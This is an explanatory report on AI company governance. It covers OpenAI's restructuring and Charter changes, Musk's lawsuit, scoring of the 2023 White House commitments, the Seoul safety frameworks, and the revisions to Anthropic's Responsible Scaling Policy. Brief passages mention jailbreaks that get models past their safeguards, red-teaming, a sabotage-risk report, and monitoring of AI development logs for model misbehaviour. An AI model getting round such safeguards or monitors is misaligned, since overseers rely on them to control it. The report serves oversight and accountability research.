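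The cap was also meant to limit the incentive that OpenAI had warned about. That incentive is back now that the change has removed the ceiling on investors' returns. The Foundation shares it because its own wealth now rises with the share price, which could make its directors more reluctant to stop a profitable release.

### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware and California agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for a list of commitments. These gave humanity something closer to a representative. Under Delaware law the attorney general acts for the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*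 (2025), which OpenAI signed, contains the more detailed terms. Between them, the two states obtained these:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but is not a member of that board.
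- The company must publish the Charter, as the description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. It must also pay for any experts that the attorney general hires to review them.

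Disputes over the Californian terms go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI's earlier promises had no comparable provisions. In 2019 the company wrote that it was "legally and personally" committed to its mission, but also that it might update its structure as the world changed, and it later changed that structure.

The terms leave OpenAI a lot of discretion. Notice gives California time to prepare a legal challenge, but no veto. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give them up. The safety committee can stop a release, but nothing in the agreement obliges it to.

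The legal status of the assist clause is especially unclear. California's agreement requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, which contains the clause. A judge might conclude that OpenAI has promised California to follow the clause, or only to keep the Charter online. Changes to the Charter are also not on the list of changes that require 21 days' notice.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its ...". The overlap between the two boards supports his view. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also to sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to remove one of the seven from the company's board. Directors who have approved a plan for the company may be less willing to challenge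 it as trustees of the Foundation.

The nonprofit's board tried to assert itself once, when it removed Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he soon returned. That is a poor precedent for a committee that may one day have to stop a valuable product, although the committee now has written powers and can complain to two state governments. California has since sued OpenAI over its safeguards, in a November 2026 case that "How a broken pledge can be enforced" covers.

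### The Charter beside "Our principles"

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* under Altman's name (Altman, 2026). It sets out five principles to guide the company's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It covers most of the Charter's subjects, but usually in a looser form.

| The Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
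| Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | The same mission | Kept, without the definition of AGI |
| Count the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps others to achieve it | Nothing | Dropped |
| Avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power" | Resist the consolidation of power, and have democratic processes make key decisions | Kept and widened, but without a method |
| Owe the primary duty to humanity, and minimise conflicts of interest | Nothing | Dropped |
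| Do the research that makes AGI safe, and get others to adopt it | Make safe systems and continue alignment work | Weakened: no promise to spread the research |
| Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assist it | Expect periods of working with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further | Replaced by an expectation with no trigger |
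| Stay at the cutting edge of capabilities | Buy huge amounts of compute and build infrastructure | Dropped as a principle, continued in practice |
| Cooperate with other institutions | Work with companies, governments and society on new risks | Kept |
| Publish most research now and less later, while sharing more safety research | Nothing on publishing research | Dropped |

Unlike the Charter, Altman's new text also promises users broad freedom in how they use OpenAI's products, asks governments to consider new economic models and commits OpenAI to explaining changes in its principles. The passage about periods of solving safety problems "before proceeding further" could also apply more widely than the assist clause, because it could justify a pause even when no rival is ahead. But Altman only expects such periods to come and doesn't promise to stop.

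The new document does not mention stepping aside, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, concluded that OpenAI will no longer do so. That probably goes too far, because OpenAI kept the Charter on its website after April 2026 and its agreement with California still requires it to publish the Charter. The company now has two documents describing its principles, one with the clause and one without, and has not explained which prevails. An employee who had to guess would have good reason to follow the newer one, which the chief executive signed.

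OpenAI had already trimmed its mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" during its restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the cut to the 2024 version, in which OpenAI deleted almost everything except one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The deletion matters less because the 2025 terms included safety in the duties of the company's directors, where it has more legal force than in a mission statement.

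Altman gives several reasons for revising the principles. He says the future is hard to predict, so OpenAI must be ready to change its positions as it learns. He adds that the company is "a much larger force in the world" than it was, and that it may sometimes have to limit what users can do to protect society. His main example is OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, which he now calls misplaced but credits with leading the company to "iterative deployment", releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each one.

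These are sensible reasons to be willing to revise an eight-year-old document, but they don't explain why the assist clause is missing. One could argue that the clause suited a world in which a single project might get far ahead, and that helping one leader achieves little when several developers are close together. Altman does not make that argument, or any other about the clause, even though he promises in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different kind of restraint, which "OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI becomes" covers.

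### Access for users and a share of control

Altman begins the principles with a choice between a future in which a few companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. OpenAI hopes to bring about the second by getting general AI to as many users as it can. When OpenAI took its first formal step towards a stock-market listing that June, Altman published a post arguing for broad distribution of AI over control by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

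The objection is that access to AI does not give a person a share in controlling it. A ChatGPT subscriber can use the model to write a contract or start a business, but cannot inspect the model, stop OpenAI from withdrawing it, vote for OpenAI's directors or influence what the company trains next. If a billion more people signed up, OpenAI would have more power, because more people would depend on its decisions.

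Access still has some value because, if everyone can use strong AI, officials and employers have less of an advantage over ordinary people than if only institutions had it. Widespread use also teaches many people what the systems can do, which makes it harder for a company to mislead the public about them. But these benefits last only as long as the company keeps selling its best models at a price people can afford.

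Altman accepts the distinction. He writes that "in addition to giving everyone access to AI", society needs democratic processes for key decisions, so that AI laboratories do not make them alone. He does not name a process, a decision that OpenAI would hand over, or a date. As in the Corvane example, the promise is easy to keep because nobody can test it. A concrete step, such as letting a public body appoint some of the Foundation's directors, would do more to meet the objection than wider access to AI.

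### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its founding promises in a federal court in California. He had given the nonprofit $38 million before he fell out with the other founders, and he later started a competing company, xAI. In August 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had taken money given for a public purpose and used it to build a private business, and that Microsoft had helped them.

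Michigan Public (2026) reported that a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce.

The court never settled that question. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so the breach, or his discovery of it, had to have come after August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and, by his account, OpenAI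 removed the profit cap.

The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer called the outcome substantive and accused Musk of saving his claims to use as a weapon against a competitor. Musk's lawyer called the outcome technical and said he would appeal. The judge suggested that an appeal might be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reported.

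The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. It does show a difficulty in enforcing a pledge that a company changes in stages. OpenAI created a capped for-profit in 2019, took more and more outside money, and abolished the cap in 2025. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the mission still came first and the nonprofit was still in charge, but a donor who waited for clearer proof risked missing the deadline to sue.

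### The share offering

Three weeks after the verdict, on 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), the company explained that it expected the news to leak. It had not chosen a date for the offering, and said some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

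In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety", he said in an interview, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also defended the company's complicated structure. He argued that the mission may sometimes call for choices that seem to hurt the business and its investors, and that OpenAI has put up with the structure for so long because of moments like this one.

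The delay is weaker evidence of restraint because OpenAI already had commercial reasons to wait. In June, The Decoder (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the company was leaning towards an offering in 2027. Technology markets were volatile, and shares in SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, had performed poorly after its own record offering. Altman was also pushing for a valuation of $1 trillion, above the last private figure of $730 billion. His concern about safety may be sincere, but the company's advisers were already recommending a delay, so the decision shows little about what OpenAI would give up for safety.

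By staying private, OpenAI avoids the pressure of a daily share price while it decides whether to slow down. It also avoids having to publish the regular audited accounts required of a listed company, which would show outsiders how much it spends on computing and how badly it needs its next model to sell.

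## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

OpenAI chose its founding promises itself, but in 2023 it also signed a list of commitments that the Biden administration had proposed to a group of AI companies. Because the companies all signed nearly the same text, outsiders could compare how well each one kept its commitments.

Seven companies signed the commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes the commitments as "an important bridge to government action".

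### The eight commitments

| | What the companies promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons, hacking and self-replication | How much testing is enough, and whether a bad result stops a release |
| 2 | Share information about dangerous capabilities and evaded safeguards with governments and other companies | What to share, and how soon |
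| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff | What level of security |
| 4 | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Which flaws qualify |
| 5 | Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | How hard the mark must be to remove |
| 6 | Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests | How much detail, since companies may withhold what they think irresponsible to publish |
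| 7 | Research risks to society, empower trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children | Nearly everything |
| 8 | Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, train workers and students, and help citizens understand AI | Whether ordinary commercial work counts |

The companies also left the scope uncertain. The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Ee and O'Brien called this focus on frontier models notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Most of the September signatories were well behind the frontier, so the White House changed their threshold to anything more powerful than the company's own best model. Nobody defined "overall more powerful", and a small model that was unusually good at designing toxins could fall below both thresholds.

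Several commitments call for outside scrutiny, but according to AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), they don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies agreed to no penalty for breaking a commitment, and only the sixth required them to publish anything.

### How the companies scored

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani carried out the first comprehensive check, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents for evidence up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's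 flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3. A company earned a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met.

The average score was 53.3%, though this varies between 52% and 54% across versions of the paper. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7% and IBM 53.3%. No other company scored above 50%, and Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points out of 30.

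The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The July group had two more months to act, but both groups had at least 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better. The scores within the July group support this explanation and suggest that the type of company matters more than when it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7%, below the September average. The other six July signatories averaged 74.4%, and all are large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety.

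Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

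### OpenAI's score, worked through

| Commitment | Points | Share | What OpenAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% | |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 100% | |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 66.7% | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Reports from outsiders | 2 of 2 | 100% | |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 of 4 | 100% | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71.4% | A full account of limitations; a list of appropriate uses |
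| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 66.7% | Helping citizens understand AI |
| **Total** | **25 of 30** | **83.3%** | |

Wang and colleagues divide 25 by 30, which gives every indicator the same weight. Commitments with more indicators therefore count for more. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total, while rewards for outside reports make up less than 7%. Averaging the percentages in the third column would instead give the eight commitments equal weight, and OpenAI would score 85%.

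That is a small increase, but Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77.1%, because it earned all seven points for public reporting and none of the three for society's greatest challenges. OpenAI's lead would grow from 3.3 points to almost eight without any change in what either company had done.

Neither method considers how much harm a failure could do. Three of the 30 indicators concern the security of model weights, so a company could leave its weights unguarded and still score 90%. A company loses as many points for not publishing a list of appropriate uses as for having no programme to catch an employee who steals the model. For a reader worried mainly about stolen models, the 17% is much more useful than the overall ranking.

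### What a zero means

A company scores zero on an indicator if it did nothing or if it did the work but didn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the public may fairly judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made their commitments publicly and say they favour transparency. Since the scores are based only on the companies' own documents, any company can also raise its score by publishing more.

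The objection is that the companies mostly never promised to publish, since 23 of the 30 indicators belong to commitments that didn't require it. A company with excellent defences may not want to describe them publicly in case that helps attackers, and one that warned the government about a dangerous capability may not be free to say so. Wang and colleagues answer that some disclosure must be possible, because public documents show at least one company meeting each indicator for weight security. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme without giving details that would help someone evade it.

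That is a good reason to ask the other companies for more, but it does not show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Meta's score of zero is especially hard to interpret, because the commitment concerns unreleased weights and anyone could download Llama 3.3's weights.

The method can also be too generous. A company that makes no audio or images automatically gets all four points for marking them, which is partly why that commitment has the highest average, 92.2%. Palantir, which mainly sells data software, benefits most. Its detailed score table in the longer version of the study shows 14 points, but seven are automatic: four for marking content, and three for weight security because it is not a frontier developer. On the remaining 23 indicators, Palantir earned seven points, or about 30%. The study also treats those three security points inconsistently. The 17% average for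 weight security and the count of eleven companies with zero exclude them. Including them raises the average to 22.9% and lowers the count to ten.

Companies may also get credit for weak efforts. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the findings of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work. He found that most companies technically met most commitments, but often feebly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

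Stein-Perlman also found that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point for including them. They cite the programme's 2023 announcement, so a later change of policy doesn't explain the disagreement. If Stein-Perlman is right, OpenAI drops to 24 points and ties with Anthropic for first place.

Red-teaming raises a similar problem. OpenAI received all three points for it, but Transformer relays a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues used yes-or-no indicators, which can't show whether testing was rushed, and they excluded press reports.

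Two of the researchers read the same documents, separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The team settled the remaining 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive given that two people who each awarded points at random to about half of the combinations would agree around half the time. Because the scoring left so much room for judgement, a gap of one or two points between companies means very little, though the gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for differences in judgement to explain.

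### Did the commitments change what companies did?

Even if every point in the study is correct, the companies might have done all of it without signing anything. OpenAI launched its reward programme in April 2023, three months before it made the commitment. Wang and colleagues' automated searches covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signatures. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through a task force, for which the study cites a source from 2019. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they also do this to sell them.

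In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories for their own accounts of their progress on the commitments, and six replied. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, companies were doing more red-teaming and marking more of their content, but it was unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

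To test whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, researchers would have had to score the signatories before July 2023 and again afterwards, and do the same for similar companies that never signed. If the signatories improved more, that would suggest that the commitments helped. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making any such commitment, partly to show whether the companies are doing anything new.

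The Frontier Model Forum is one of the more likely effects of the commitments. The companies promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety information, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum the same month. The timing suggests a connection, although they may have planned it already. A commitment can also be useful without changing anything at first, if it makes a company reluctant to abandon a good practice when money is tight, but a single round of scores can't detect that either.

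### The Munich elections accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI-generated election content at the Munich Security Conference. Their eight pledges included detecting and labeling such content, sharing methods with each other and being open with the public about their work.

A year later, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, checked what the companies had done. Its report, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), draws on three opportunities the companies had to report their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the center's own request in December. The center found that 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than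 half took up either of the other opportunities. Across all three, companies covered an average of 66.4% of the pledges.

The researchers graded the companies more leniently than Wang and colleagues did, allowing a middle rating for partial progress and using the best of each company's three ratings on a pledge as its final one. They also handled irrelevant pledges more sensibly. For example, they marked Arm's pledges on moderating content as not applicable because Arm designs processors and runs no social network. Wang and colleagues would have had to give each of those pledges either a point or a zero.

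Like the White House study, the Brennan Center (2025) counted silence against a company, entering "commitment not met" in its company-by-company ratings wherever it had no submission. The rule is easier to defend here because the Munich signatories had promised transparency and had three chances to provide it. A company that ignored all three broke at least that pledge, whatever it was doing in private.

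Neither group of researchers could examine a company's internal work. The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true, though some gave very little detail. X, formerly Twitter, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe what the teams did. Google gave details, including a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. The institute found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but this doesn't show that the accord worked, since nobody knows what would have happened without it.

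The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists meetings as its follow-up, including a round table with 25 representatives of companies, governments, universities and civil society in February 2025. The Brennan Center proposes that signatories pay into a common fund for independent auditors, and that a board of outside experts supervise the auditors. The fictional company Corvane picked and paid its own testers, which companies would no longer do under this proposal.

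### After the change of administration

The 2023 commitments have no end date. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the companies intend to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force". It doesn't specify whose regulations count, or who decides whether they are similar enough. A company could argue that the European Union's AI Act has already replaced some of the commitments, or that only an American law could do so.

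Biden followed the commitments with an executive order on AI, which President Trump withdrew early in 2025, as AEI's *2025 Tech Year in Review* (2025) notes. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments themselves. The companies had made promises about their own conduct, so withdrawing the order, which instructed federal agencies, did not release the companies from those promises.

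In 2023 the Biden administration promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. In practice it was the commitments' only overseer, and it left office in January 2025. The text of the commitments is now in an archive of its website. Anthropic had set up a public page matching each of its commitments to what it had done, and Wang and colleagues recommend that every major developer do the same, although companies with such pages are still assessing themselves.

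By then, governments had turned to other voluntary promises. Nine of the White House signatories were among the companies that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The Trump administration obtained its own accord in September 2026.

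## Safety frameworks that promise to hold a model back

The companies that signed the 2023 commitments agreed to test their models for dangers, but did not specify what they would do if they found one. A safety framework is supposed to fill that gap with a published policy on which capabilities would make a company strengthen its safeguards and when it would hold a model back. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

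### How a framework works

Anthropic's handling of biological weapons illustrates the five steps.

1. *Name a danger.* Anthropic's list includes helping people to make chemical or biological weapons.
2. *Set a threshold.* In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the line is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
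3. *Test for it.* Staff and outside experts question the model, and may run laboratory trials to see how much it helps people.
4. *Require safeguards.* A model past the threshold needs a package called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It includes stronger protection for the model weights and classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones.
5. *Hold the model back.* If the safeguards are not ready, the company does not release the model, and may stop training it.

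The third step has proved the hardest. In announcing its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that a model could enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. Proper trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials finish, and the results have been ambiguous. As a precaution, Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It could do so because it found the costs reasonable. A company facing more expensive safeguards could interpret the same ambiguous results as a reason not to adopt them.

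Companies rarely announce that they have taken the fifth step, but OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after internal safety tests. "OpenAI's proposal to limit how capable AI becomes" covers this case.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. The UK government listed them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Some were from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whereas the White House had previously signed up only American and Canadian developers and one British one.

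Each company promised to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, the signatories also said they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. This promise is stronger than any in the White House text, but each company chooses its own thresholds and could set them so high that it would never have to stop.

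The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks, though the commitments contain no penalty for being late. By March, four more companies had signed and twelve had published, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Ten of the twelve were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had signed later. The original signatories missing from METR's count were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR counted about a month after the deadline, so fewer than twelve companies may have published on time.

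### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework, but critics soon questioned whether it was keeping its other Seoul promises. On 25 March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limits. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, describes what followed. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken its promises. A week later Google published a card that did not mention outside testing, and on 28 April it added a reference to external testers without naming them.

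That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. TIME reported that the institute received the model only after its release.

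Whether Google broke its word depends on which promise is meant. The signatories promised to assess risks before deployment, but set no date for publishing the results. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of that commitment. The companies also did not promise that a government would test every model before release, although a test that starts after release cannot find a problem before the public does.

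PauseAI has a better case that Google broke another promise, which was to explain what part outsiders such as governments play in testing. Google did not publicly confirm the institute's role until months after the release, although reporters had asked about it.

Google's use of the word "experimental" also shows how a company can avoid a duty by choosing a label. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to name its testers. Nolan notes that OpenAI similarly declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Nobody has the job of ruling on such claims, so Google and its critics could both keep insisting they were right.

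### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic made the clearest promise to stop, then withdrew most of it in 2026. Its changelog records these main steps:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps that promise; replaces fixed tests with a reasoned case that a model is far from the thresholds; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
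| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the AI-research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaces the general promise to pause with plans, public reports and promises that depend on rivals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Redefines the AI-research threshold; strengthens outside review |

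Some of the early changes were sensible. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed work, and it disclosed that it had once finished three days late. Version 2.2 is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first applied the standard. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, but Anthropic was relaxing a standard that it had to meet itself.

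Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the original version as a commitment to pause development and deployment. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It recommends that at each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but it writes of its recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

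A footnote to the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. The 2026 revision made this concern about rivals central to the policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The American government had shown little interest in safety rules. And one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic added that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

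Revising the policy openly was more honest than keeping the old wording and defining the later safeguards so loosely that Anthropic would always pass. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones press ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise until then and explained to the public why it had to break it, but it avoided that pressure by changing the policy early.

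The new policy adds more disclosure, including a Risk Report that Anthropic must publish every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers already create, its board must approve the report, and so must its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the board. Anthropic also sets itself public goals, which are not binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 the company had met one of them, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways round its biological safeguards.

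Critics have found the reports themselves less convincing. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had conceded versions of his objections in its August report without changing its conclusions. He also wanted the trust to use its new power to request an outside review, though reviewers can only embarrass Anthropic and cannot stop a release.

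### One threshold, from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic added a threshold for automating AI research to its safety framework in 2024, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other danger closer before anyone was ready. In 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for AI that could do an entry-level researcher's job and one for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of these lines, but that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

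Under the current definition, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

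In its August 2026 report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two, the threshold that triggers consequences under its policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but the measurement is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

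On 10 November Anthropic disclosed, in a filing for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Acting on a forecast makes sense, because the research behind faster progress is already done by the time test results show it. But Zinner points out that Anthropic has withheld forecasts that outsiders would need to check its judgement. He also found no separate announcement that it had met the threshold.

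Anthropic's original policy required it to stop if a model reached a new level without the right safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and check its models more thoroughly for bad behaviour. An outside review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out important information. When it announced the finding, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November it paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed its next training run ("Anthropic's plan to slow the frontier").

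### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay models past this threshold in some circumstances, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
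| A careless rival is close behind or ahead, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

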